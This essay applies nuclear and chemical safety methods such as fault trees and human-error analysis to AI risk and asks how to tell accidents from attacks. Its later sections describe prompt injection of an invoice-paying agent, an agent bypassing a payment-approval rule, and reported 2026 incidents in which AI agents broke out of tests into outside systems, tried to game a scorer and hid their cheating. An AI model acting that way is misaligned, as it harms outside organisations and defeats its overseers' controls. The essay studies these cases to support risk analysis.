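# Weighing accidents against deliberate attacks in AI risk analysis: methods from nuclear and chemical safety

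## How engineers analyse failure, human error and attack

Nuclear and chemical plants hold materials that can kill people well beyond the site boundary, and engineers have spent more than half a century developing formal methods for analysing how that might happen. Most of these methods deal with accidents, meaning unintended harm from equipment failure, human error, design faults or natural events. A separate group deals with attacks, meaning deliberate harm or attempts to cause it. An attack on a plant or other system, from inside or outside, is also called sabotage. Engineers call protection against accidents safety and protection against attacks security, and over several decades they have partly combined the two.

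People who analyse AI risks also have to consider both accidents and attacks. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The agent may send a large sum to the wrong account because it misreads a document, or because somebody forged the document to make it do so. The company loses the money either way, but an analyst still has to decide how to weigh the mistake against the forgery when setting priorities and choosing what to spend money on. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers adapt the classical tools of safety engineering. Engineers built most of those tools for accidents, so it helps to see how they work on accidents before applying them to attacks.

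### What "weight" can mean

An analyst who says that accidents outweigh attacks may mean that accidents have the higher expected loss (average yearly damage), that the top-ranked scenario is an accident, or that accidents should get more of the protective budget. People switch between these meanings without noticing, even though they can give different answers for the same system.

In an invented example, the invoice agent has four unrelated ways to pay wrongly by accident, each costing £30,000 in an average year, and is exposed to one kind of attack costing £80,000. Accidents account for £120,000 of the £200,000 expected loss, or 60%, but the attack ranks first because each accident scenario costs much less on its own. A check on new payees costs £5,000 a year and removes nearly all of the attack loss. Each accident needs its own remedy, which costs £20,000 a year and saves £25,000. All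 five measures are worth buying, for a total of £85,000 a year. It is therefore consistent for the attack to make up 40% of the expected loss, rank first and warrant only about 6% of the prevention budget.

Rank order is the least reliable of the three senses. If the analyst merges her four accident scenarios into one line headed "payment errors", accidents move to the top of the ranking, though nothing about the company has changed. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, note that every scenario in a risk analysis is really a category ("pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), so the list can always be divided more finely or more coarsely.

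Kaplan and Garrick argue that nobody can call a risk acceptable in isolation; a decision-maker has to compare options, each with its costs, benefits and risks. On their account, a small risk is unacceptable if it could be removed cheaply, and a much larger one may be acceptable if it brings enough benefit. The right share of effort to spend on a risk therefore depends on the cost of reducing it, not only on its share of losses.

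Analysts dispute whether anyone can estimate the probability that somebody will attack. Expected loss, which looks like the most solid of the three, depends on that probability when it is applied to attacks. A common formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and the size of the loss.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm without anyone intending it, such as a tank of chlorine, a hot reactor core, or an AI agent with access to a bank account. A threat is an adversary with some capability and some intent to cause harm. Touzet and colleagues accordingly use "threat modelling" for the part of risk modelling in which the path to harm usually includes someone who intends it.

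How much risk a hazard poses depends on the safeguards against it. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, which acts as a safeguard. In a plant, a safeguard is any device, procedure or person meant to stop a sequence of events before it ends in harm.

They then define risk as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet made of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

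R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites this definition for the view that a quantitative account of risk must include both the probability and the consequences of each failure scenario.

Kaplan and Garrick reject the shortcut "risk is probability times consequence". An expected loss of £80,000 a year could mean four losses of £20,000 every year or one of £4 million every fifty years, and a company that would hardly notice the small losses may be bankrupted by the large one. They prefer a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Because the analyst is unsure of the frequencies used to draw the curve, they draw a family of curves, each marked with the analyst's confidence that the true curve lies no higher. This is a reason not to treat expected loss as the only way to weigh risks. But an analyst who has to compare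 accidents with attacks in a single ratio will end up multiplying probability by consequence anyway, and should know that the ratio leaves out both how the losses are distributed and how uncertain the frequencies are.

They also hold that risk depends on the observer. In their example, some people in Los Angeles had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching into the mailbox was not risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They use the example to make a point about knowledge, but it also describes a deliberate attack.

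A risk analysis can miss scenarios that nobody has thought of. Looking back on the early nuclear studies, Garrick ranked this incompleteness above every other criticism of quantitative risk analysis. The 1981 paper offers a partial remedy. The analyst adds a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, to estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. If an event occurs at random with frequency φ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). Suppose a type of plant has run for 1,000 plant-years without a surprise. If surprises occurred on average once per 100 plant-years, the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 22,000, so the analyst can all but rule out that frequency. If they occurred once per 10,000 plant-years, the chance would be 90%, so the record is very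 weak evidence against surprises that rare.

Chemical plants fill in the scenario list systematically with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of people who know the plant goes through its drawings one section at a time, stating what the designers intended for each, for instance that cooling water should flow from a tank to a vessel at a given rate. They then combine a fixed set of guide words (no, more, less, reverse, other than and a few more) with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature to produce deviations such as no flow, reverse flow or more pressure. For every deviation that makes physical sense, they write down what could cause it, what would follow, which safeguards are already in place and whether the plant needs another. "No flow" might lead them to a stopped pump, a closed valve or an empty tank. The result is a long table, usually with no probabilities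 or only rough grades. The guide words make even a tired team consider deviations that would not have occurred to them, but the team must still think of the causes themselves.

### Event trees and fault trees

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) quantifies such a list. The analyst sets out the accident sequences, estimates how often each occurs and how bad it is, and adds up the results. The analysis relies mainly on two kinds of diagram.

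An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event, a disturbance such as the loss of normal cooling that requires the plant's safety systems to respond. The tree forks at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Each path ends with the plant safe or damaged, and the path's frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the way.

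In a fault tree, the analyst works backwards from one harmful event, called the top event. She asks what could immediately cause it, then asks the same of each cause, until she reaches basic events that she does not need to break down further. The reference text is still the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for a training course at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Two kinds of gate join the events. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above. For example, a valve may be stuck closed because of a hardware failure, a human error, or a test that left it shut. If the events are joined by an AND gate, all of them must occur. In one of the handbook's examples, a site loses all its own direct-current power only if both diesel generators and the battery fail.

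If the input events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities. At an OR gate with two inputs, it is the sum of their probabilities minus the product. The product is negligible when both probabilities are small.

A large tree may contain thousands of gates, so analysts reduce it to cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if no event can be left out. In the power example, the only minimal cut set is the failure of both generators and the battery. If both generators drew on one fuel tank, which the handbook does not assume, an empty tank and a dead battery would form a second minimal cut set, with two events instead of three. Adding "generator 1 fails" to this second set would still give a cut set, but not a minimal one. The list of minimal cut sets shows a design's weak points,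 and analysts can write it before they have any probabilities.

Vesely and colleagues note that a fault tree covers only the faults that lead to the chosen top event, and of those only the ones the analyst finds most credible. A diamond marks an event that the analyst has chosen not to develop, because it matters too little or because information is lacking. They advise developing the tree only to the level of detail at which failure data exist.

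Engineers also distinguish failures from faults. If an attendant raises a drawbridge at the wrong moment, the bridge has not failed, because it opened on command. The opening is still a fault, and it belongs in the fault tree along with the attendant. The entry would be the same whether he was careless or malicious.

### How an error by an operator gets a number

Engineers can use failure records to estimate how often pumps and valves fail, but human error is harder to estimate because one operator does many different things under many different conditions. The standard nuclear method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces it to a 1962 symposium paper by Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories. Swain and his colleagues spent the rest of that decade collecting human performance data, mainly to support nuclear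 weapons assembly. By 1975 the method was part of the Reactor Safety Study, the pioneering American assessment of accident risk at commercial reactors. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives the full procedure in draft form, and the final version followed in 1983.

The analyst first breaks a job into tasks, using the written procedures and then interviews and observation, since people do not always follow procedures. For each task, she lists the possible errors and estimates the chance of each, the chance that nobody catches it in time, and the consequences if nobody does. The human error probability is the chance that a person gets a given task wrong when called on to do it. According to Boring, ordinary values for skilled actions lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the full range runs from 1 in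 100,000 to certain failure.

Swain and Guttmann give the example of a back-up diesel generator that a technician takes out of service every Monday for a test. They suppose that he forgets to put it back with probability 0.01, and that an inspector who checks straight afterwards misses the mistake with probability 0.1. The error then goes uncaught with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, leaving the generator out of service for the 168 hours until the next test. Another check at the start of the fifth day, with a 0.05 chance of missing the fault, reduces the average outage after an uncaught error to 104.4 hours. The chance of finding the generator out of service at a random moment drops from 0.001 to about 0.0006. Analysts enter this figure in a fault tree beside the generator's mechanical failures and treat it the same way.

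These base figures hold for average conditions, so the analyst adjusts them for performance shaping factors such as stress, training, the time available, the wording of procedures and the layout of the controls. The handbook has four levels of stress, and errors are least likely at the second lowest, because a bored operator misses things too. Many later methods apply the factors as multipliers. Suppose the analyst judges that a severe shortage of time makes an error ten times as likely and that high stress doubles it again. A base error probability of 0.001 then becomes 0.02 (the multipliers are illustrative). NRC guidance for SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP, has the analyst follow the same steps in order: decide whether the failure is one of diagnosis or of action, rate the factors, adjust the probability, then correct for dependence.

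Beginners often misjudge the dependence between errors. Two errors are independent if the chance of one is the same whether or not the other has happened, and errors by the same crew rarely are. Swain and Guttmann describe two ways errors become linked. One error can change the conditions for the next, as when a mistake makes an operator anxious and therefore more likely to make another. Or both can have a common cause, such as stress, a shared expectation of what the instruments will show, or a badly set test device that leads a technician to miscalibrate several sensors. A colleague who checks the work may also miss an error because he trusts the person who did it.

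Dependence between two tasks is best estimated from data on how often the second fails after the first has failed. Such data are rare, so THERP offers five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, with a formula for each. If *p* is the ordinary error probability of the second task, its error probability after a failure on the first is (1 + 19*p*)/20 at low dependence, (1 + 6*p*)/7 at moderate and (1 + *p*)/2 at high. With *p* at 0.01, these come to about 0.06, 0.15 and 0.5. Two people who each make an error once in 100 times will both make one once in 10,000 times if they are independent, and about once in 200 if they are highly dependent. This fifty-fold difference depends on an analyst's judgement of how the two people work together.

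Swain and Guttmann say that most of their human error probabilities are extrapolated from related measurements, some only marginally related, or based on their own judgment as experimental psychologists with long experience of such systems. They call their models hypotheses, trust them most for routine work that follows rules, and describe applications to unusual operations as highly speculative. Their uncertainty bounds usually run from a third to three times the stated figure, or from a tenth to ten times. They also acknowledge that operators may take extra actions nobody asked for, and that no analyst can foresee them all. They think the figures are good enough to compare one plant arrangement with another and to make rough comparisons among plants.

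Much of the human-error part of an accident estimate is disciplined guesswork, and in this it resembles an attack estimate. But analysts can check parts of it against a long history of routine operation.

### An invented plant, worked through

This example uses made-up numbers for a fictional plant with a vessel that must stay cool. The normal cooling stops 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Two pumps, A and B, should then start automatically, and either can cool the vessel by itself. Each fails with probability 0.01. If both fail, an operator can open a reserve valve that lets in water from a tank, but fails to do so with probability 0.1. If the valve also stays shut, the vessel overheats.

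The event tree is easiest to follow as counts over a million years of operation. Normal cooling stops 100,000 times. Pump A fails on 1,000 of those occasions, pump B also fails on 10 of the 1,000, and the operator misses the valve on one of the 10. If the failures are independent, the vessel overheats once in a million years.

But the pumps are of the same make, and the same crew maintains them. If a shared cause, such as a wrongly fitted seal, disables both at once with probability 0.001, they fail together on 100 of the 100,000 occasions over the million years. The operator prevents overheating on 90 of those, and the other 10 end in overheating. This adds one in 100,000 to the yearly probability of overheating, ten times as much as the independent failures.

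All cooling water also has to pass through one thick pipe to reach the vessel. If the pipe breaks, neither the pumps nor the valve can help. The engineers expect such a break once in 100 million years.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cooling stops; pump A fails; pump B fails; valve stays shut | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Normal cooling stops; shared cause disables both pumps; valve stays shut | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
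| Thick pipe breaks | none needed | 1 in 100,000,000 |

The first two lines add up to 11 overheatings in a million years, or one in about 91,000 years. The pipe would add 0.01 to the 11, less than 0.1 per cent, so the analyst drops it as negligible and spends her time on the pumps. Analysts routinely screen out minor contributors, and the American standard for nuclear PRA has a whole part on the requirements for screening hazards.

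The table also shows where spending would help. A third pump of the same make would cut the independent failures to almost nothing, but if the shared cause disables all three pumps, the total would only fall from 11 to about 10. Halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce the total to 6. Halving the operator's error probability would do slightly better, reducing it to 5.5, because his error appears in both of the table's significant lines.

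Or the plant could post a second operator to check on the first. If the two were independent, the chance that both miss the valve would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the total would drop tenfold, to 1.1 in a million years. With high dependence, the second operator misses the valve 55% of the time when the first has missed it, and the total drops only to about 6 in a million years. Assuming independence would therefore make the plant look more than five times as safe as it is.

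None of these results is precise. If the operator's 0.1 could as easily be 0.03 or 0.3, the total could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 in a million years, and that range leaves out any uncertainty about the pumps. The comparisons are more reliable than the total. The shared cause matters ten times as much as the independent failures whatever the operator's true figure, because that figure multiplies both.

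### Causes that do not choose their moment

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 by 0.01 by 0.1 is valid only if these events have no tendency to coincide beyond what the numbers already account for. Pump B's breakdown is not timed to coincide with pump A's. The operator's lapse is no more likely when it would be fatal, except through effects such as stress, which the analyst can include in the probability. Where engineers know of a link, they include it as a shared cause or as a probability that depends on what has already gone wrong.

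Engineers do the same for natural events that can damage many parts of a plant at once. The American Nuclear Society's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) has analysts sort earthquakes by strength and work out the effects of each strength. A weak earthquake might lead only to a manual shutdown. A stronger one might cut off outside power, and a very strong one might also break the anchorage of pipes or vessels. The method can handle an earthquake that disables several safeguards at once because geologists can estimate how often earthquakes occur, and their timing doesn't depend on whether a pump is out of service for repair.

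The people who built these methods explicitly distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents and errors. Swain and Guttmann exclude malevolent behaviour and study people "who intend to do the correct thing but sometimes fail in this intent". In their list of possible top events, Vesely and colleagues suggest that the analyst of a lost submarine might separate failure under hostile attack from failure in routine operation. The ANS standard covers fires, floods, high winds and earthquakes, and explicitly excludes only deliberate hazards such as sabotage and terrorism. The 2024 edition, issued by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), contains only minimal editorial changes.

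The logic of a fault tree does not depend on motive, so nuclear plants can adapt their accident trees to analyse sabotage. However, the accident frequencies do not apply to sabotage, because someone who wants the vessel to overheat can make several things fail together or wait for a day when one of them is already out of order. Similarly, the estimate that the thick pipe would fail once in 100 million years assumes that nobody is trying to break it.

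## Telling an accident from an attack

An analyst who learns from past events has to know which of them somebody caused on purpose. The usual test is whether a person intended the harm. Most cases are easy to classify, such as a leak caused by corrosion or a fire set by an arsonist. The harder cases involve people who mean to do one thing and cause another and, more recently, machines that pursue a goal.

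### Four hard cases

Suppose the inspector who checks the back-up generator after its Monday test has quarrelled with his manager, and one Monday he goes home without looking at it. He meant to skip the check, but he may not have meant any harm. If he hoped the generator would fail when the plant needed it, this is sabotage, but if he had just stopped caring, it is an accident. Safety specialists call the second case a violation, meaning that someone knowingly broke a rule without wanting the result. It fits badly into either set of figures, because the inspector wasn't trying to do the right thing, as Swain and Guttmann assume people are, and he wasn't an adversary either.

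The inspector's timing matters more to the calculation than his mood, and analysts care about intention largely because it can affect timing. If bad temper keeps him away on a random Monday, the chance of an uncaught error that day rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and a fault tree can account for the change. If he stays away because he has noticed that the generator is still disconnected, he is deliberately making his lapse coincide with the technician's, and multiplying the probabilities of the two lapses gives the wrong answer.

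An event is also hard to classify when an outsider exploits an insider's negligence. Suppose a clerk writes the password to the payments system on a note, and a visiting thief reads it and uses it. The loss is an attack because the thief intended it, but it also depended on an ordinary human error. Filing the whole event under attacks loses evidence about how often clerks are careless, while filing it under human error treats the thief's arrival as bad luck. An analyst does better to record the note as an error and the theft as an attack that relied on it. This doesn't work if the thief talked the clerk into giving the password away, because the thief then caused the error deliberately and its everyday frequency no longer applies.

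The AI agent that pays a company's invoices can be tricked in a similar way. A fraudster sends an invoice containing text that tells the agent to pay a new account. The agent does not reliably separate its employer's instructions from text in the documents it reads, so it pays. Specialists call this prompt injection, and it is an attack by the intention test. But suppose an honest supplier accidentally leaves an internal note in an invoice, and the agent takes the note for an instruction and sends the money to the wrong account. The agent has malfunctioned in the same way, and its log may look the same. The two losses differ only in the sender's purpose, which the log doesn't contain.

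Now suppose the company has told the agent to clear all invoices by Friday and to get a manager's approval for any payment above £10,000. The manager is on holiday, and the agent finds a way to pay a £15,000 invoice without her approval. Nobody at the company wanted this and no outsider was involved, so it counts as an accident under a test that covers only people's actions and intentions. But this was unlike a pump failure, because the agent searched for a way past the rule that kept it from finishing the task. Whether or not a machine can intend anything, the analyst can see that this safeguard is most likely to fail just when it is needed.

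### The noisy channel and the eavesdropper

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, apply the intention test to AI as a whole. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They want clearer terms partly to help funders divide money sensibly between the two. Current usage doesn't always follow this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, counts malicious use as a safety matter, so two budgets for "AI safety" may cover different things.

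A message from Alice to Bob illustrates the difference between an accident and an attack. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob repeats the computation to check that he gets the same number. With a checksum of 32 binary digits, random garbling goes undetected only about once in four billion times. But Eve, an eavesdropper who can also alter messages, knows the formula. She changes the text and computes a new checksum to match, so Bob notices nothing. This works every time, and Alice could not have predicted it from any amount of data about noise. To detect Eve's changes, she needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

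This is a convincing argument for separate tools. It helps less with classifying events as accidents or attacks, because AI produces cases that fall somewhere between random noise and a deliberate adversary.

Misuse, in the sense of a person using an AI system to harm others, falls outside both the formal definition of security and the definition of safety. Someone who asks a chatbot for disinformation and gets it has not attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations, as the security definition requires, but he intended the harm, which the safety definition excludes. Lin and colleagues nevertheless include this kind of misuse in their examples of security. They also speak of misuse "in a safety context", giving the example of a patient who relies on a chatbot's false medical advice. Most people would call that an accident, since nobody in that case means any harm.

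Incidents caused by planted text also have features of both accidents and attacks. Lin and colleagues treat a successful prompt injection as a security breach, but they trace an agent's vulnerability to it partly to an overly trusting nature, which they class as a safety flaw. That is a reasonable account of the causes, but an incident register with a single column for "accident or attack" allows only one answer.

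An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is the hardest case to classify. Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives (goals that differ from what the designers wanted) under safety, beside software bugs, so they count as accidents, like noise. But an agent that can complete its task only if the checksum matches may work out how to recompute it, as Eve does, even though nobody wants to deceive Bob.

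### Three things that AI writers call deliberate

Part of the confusion comes from the word "deliberate", which covers three different things in writing about AI.

An attack on the AI system aims to make it malfunction. Examples include the forged invoice and tampering with the data a model learns from. This is like sabotaging a plant, because the attacker has to get past the owner's safeguards to turn the owner's equipment into the source of harm.

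When someone misuses an AI system, the system works as its makers built it to and the harm happens elsewhere, as when a model writes persuasive letters for a fraudster. The nearest industrial equivalent is the theft of material from a plant, which leaves the plant intact and moves the danger to wherever the thief takes the material. Misuse is harder to count than theft, because most people who misuse an AI system log in like any other customer and remove nothing, whereas plant staff can discover a theft by checking their stores.

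Harmful actions that the system itself chooses have no close industrial counterpart, since equipment such as pumps cannot plan. The nearest is a disloyal employee, who has inside access and can plan, but he acts out of a grievance or for a bribe and knows whom he is hurting. An AI agent can cause harm while doing the job its owner gave it and while mistaken about where it is operating. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from published frameworks, allows for this by recording intent separately from whether a human or an AI caused the harm. It is an open question whether methods built for equipment failures and human sabotage can cover such actions.

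### Plants where the cause was in dispute

Industry had trouble applying the intention test long before AI. In 1981, operators at the Beaver Valley nuclear plant in Pennsylvania found a valve closed that should have been open. A routine test could have left it shut, but its lock and chain were also missing. Operators then found that someone had removed the locks and chains from valves on three other pumps, although those valves were still open. The owner, Duquesne Light, closed off the plant's most sensitive areas and had key equipment checked every two to four hours, and the FBI began looking for a culprit. The incident did not affect the plant, and its cause remained unsettled.

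The missing chains were the only evidence of tampering. If the culprit had put them back, an analyst would probably have recorded one more valve left shut by mistake and raised her estimate of how often crews do that. Because these events are so rare, one entry can noticeably change the estimated rate of either crew error or insider sabotage.

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary and killed thousands of people. Both sides in the dispute over the cause agree that water got into a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. According to the water-washing account, which Indian investigators favoured, the water came from pipes that workers were cleaning and had not properly isolated from the tank. Union Carbide maintained that a disgruntled employee had let the water in on purpose, and in 1988 Ashok Kalelkar,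 of a consulting firm the company had hired, published the case for sabotage.

Each account suited the party that held it, because the Indian government was suing the company for enormous damages. In 2010 an Indian court convicted former officials of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence, though that verdict does not by itself show how the water got in. On either account, several safeguards that might have limited the release were out of action. An analyst can therefore learn most of what Bhopal teaches about safeguards without settling the dispute, but she can't say whether the worst disaster in the history of the chemical industry should be counted as an accident or an attack.

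A 2021 incident in Oldsmar, Florida, was first reported as an attack but may have been an accident. In February of that year the county sheriff announced that an intruder had entered the computer system of the city's water-treatment plant and raised the dose of lye to a dangerous level. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once. News outlets around the world reported a cyberattack. Two years later the former city manager said that an employee had caused the change by mistake, and the FBI said that it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. The FBI's statement removes the main reason for calling the event an attack, though it does not prove that the event was an accident. A list of attacks on water plants compiled in 2022 would have included Oldsmar, and few people go back to correct such lists.

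### AI agents in other people's systems

The label given to an AI incident in July 2026 changed within five days. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company called the intruder an "attacker" and said it could not identify the model used. It supposed that someone had bypassed the restrictions on a commercial model or was running an open model without restrictions, and it reported the incident to law enforcement.

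On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been measuring how well its models could hack, and the models had left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had intentionally reduced the usual safeguards for the evaluation, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. It did not do so to harm Hugging Face.

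The Decoder noted that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In its later technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July and made the link to Hugging Face the next day. It describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

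For the people involved, "unintended" is a fair description of the intrusion, but the word fits the agents less well. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the intrusion was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. That suggests the intrusion was deliberate, even if the agents bore its target no ill will.

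So OpenAI and Hugging Face should classify the event differently. For OpenAI it was a containment failure during a routine test, which makes it an accident under the intention test. Hugging Face faced an intruder that looked for weaknesses, used stolen credentials and adapted to what it found, and defences against accidents would have been no use. If Hugging Face wants to estimate how often it will face such an intruder, it should count this one, whatever anyone intended. The article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the event an "accidental cyberattack", a clumsy term that fits both classifications.

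OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, another AI developer, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The models had been instructed to break into a fictional target and assumed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise.

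A false belief of this kind normally excuses. If a guard in a drill fires a weapon that he has good reason to think is unloaded, nobody calls him a murderer. On that reasoning Anthropic places the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, while conceding that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. Its own account gives some reason for doubt. The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

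- The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it was inside a real system, and did not stop.
- Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic says that when a model continued, it did so because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but the company describes that reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs. Anthropic had the transcripts and was open about them, but it was also classifying its own incident, as Union Carbide was in 1988. The misconfigured test explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why one of them carried on after recognising that the system was real.

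OpenAI later disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries at two outside testing partners, and attributed this to the set-up of the tests combined with the models' growing capabilities. That explanation fits partly with an accident and partly with an attack, since a wrong setting is an ordinary fault but the ability to exploit one is not. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) reported on a British evaluation in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. Deception is good evidence of intent in a human suspect, but it is weaker evidence here because, according to Greenblatt, the agents in the Hugging Face case worked hard to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

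The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October 2026 was clearly deliberate. Thieves took about $6.3 billion, and within days the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group known as TraderTraitor, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. The FBI held the North Korean state itself responsible, in a statement quoted by Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. It is less clear what kind of risk the theft is evidence of. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, in The Jerusalem Post, describes how the company's own AI became part of the theft. Binance's account, which the newspaper also covered, lists a fake job interview and an AI tool among the thieves' means. The thieves thus deceived an insider and also attacked an AI system, which they then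 used against its owner. Counting all $6.3 billion as a loss from attacks on AI would overstate the tool's role, because the fake interview and months of conventional work by the thieves also contributed. But an analyst who excludes the theft because its target was money would miss one of the largest losses in which a hijacked AI tool has played a part.

### Counting the events

The way events get into incident collections in both fields is a more basic problem than these difficulties. Because of it, an analyst can't simply read the ratio of accidents to attacks off a large collection, even if the other difficulties average out.

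For hazardous industry, Iaiani (2023), in *Synergies among safety and security in the prevention of major accidents*, built two structured databases of past security events, one for the chemical and process industries and one for offshore oil and gas. He reports that such events have increased over recent decades and that their consequences can be comparable to those of major accidents. Databases like these are useful for learning which sites attackers choose and how much damage follows, but they can't show what share of all harmful events are attacks, because they include only events already judged malicious. Dividing their totals by those in an accident register does not help much, because the register has its own threshold for seriousness and records any sabotage mistaken for a fault as an accident. Part of the reported increase may also come from investigators looking harder for intruders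 than they used to.

AI incident trackers record both accidents and deliberate harm, which should be an advantage. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports, logged 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. That increase reflects wider use of AI and more journalists writing about it, as well as more harm.

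The balance between accidents and misuse in a set of incidents depends on the unit counted. Two entries in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, illustrate this. AI writes the monitor's summaries, which do not represent the OECD's official views. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the Anthropic intrusions to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) covers more than $600 million in stolen cryptocurrency and describes how groups linked to North Korea used AI to deceive people and find weaknesses, which is misuse. Both codings are defensible. Counting entries gives one accident and one case of misuse. Counting organisations gives three on each side, since the crypto entry names three breached firms. Counting each of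 Anthropic's test runs separately gives six accidents against those three firms, and counting stolen money makes misuse almost all of the total. Kaplan and Garrick warned that a list of scenarios can always be divided more finely, and the same is true of a list of past events.

Trackers also depend on organisations looking for incidents and reporting them. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, which led to OpenAI's disclosure, which led Anthropic to search its files. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so without that chain of events the three intrusions might never have entered any database. Anthropic's review also gives the total number of runs, which is rare in this field and makes it possible to calculate a rate. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. But the models in those runs had instructions to hack and lacked the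 usual safeguards, so we can't assume the same rate for an agent that pays invoices.

Compulsory reporting would reduce this bias only if the rules covered the right events. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, cites the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill requires reporting of only a short list of severe events, and only when they occur outside structured testing. The intrusion happened during a structured test, so under that wording the bill would not have required a report.

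### What wrong labels do to the ratio

Suppose an analyst has a complete record of 100 harmful events, of which 10 were attacks. Investigators mistake 20% of the attacks for accidents, because the attacker hid the evidence or nobody looked closely. They also mistake 5% of the accidents for attacks, as may have happened at Oldsmar. Some counts in the table include halves because they are averages.

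| | Labelled attack | Labelled accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Really accidents | 4.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Total | 12.5 | 87.5 | 100 |

The record contains 12.5 attacks instead of 10, and 4.5 of them, or 36%, are really accidents. Investigators are four times as likely to mislabel an attack as they are to mislabel an accident, but there are nine times as many accidents to mislabel. The share of labelled attacks that are really accidents grows as attacks become rarer. If only 10 events in 1,000 were attacks, the same error rates would produce 57.5 labelled attacks, of which 86% would be accidents.

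An analyst who knew the error rates could correct for them. If *q* is the share of events labelled as attacks, *m* the share of attacks that pass for accidents and *f* the share of accidents that investigators call attacks, the true share of attacks is

(*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

With the figures above this is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, which gives the correct 10%. But nobody knows *m* or *f* for AI incidents, and the answer is sensitive to both. The same 12.5% of labels would imply a true share of 15.6% if investigators never mistook an accident for an attack, but 3.6% if they did so 10% of the time. *m* also changes, because a saboteur who wants an attack to look like an accident will try to raise it.

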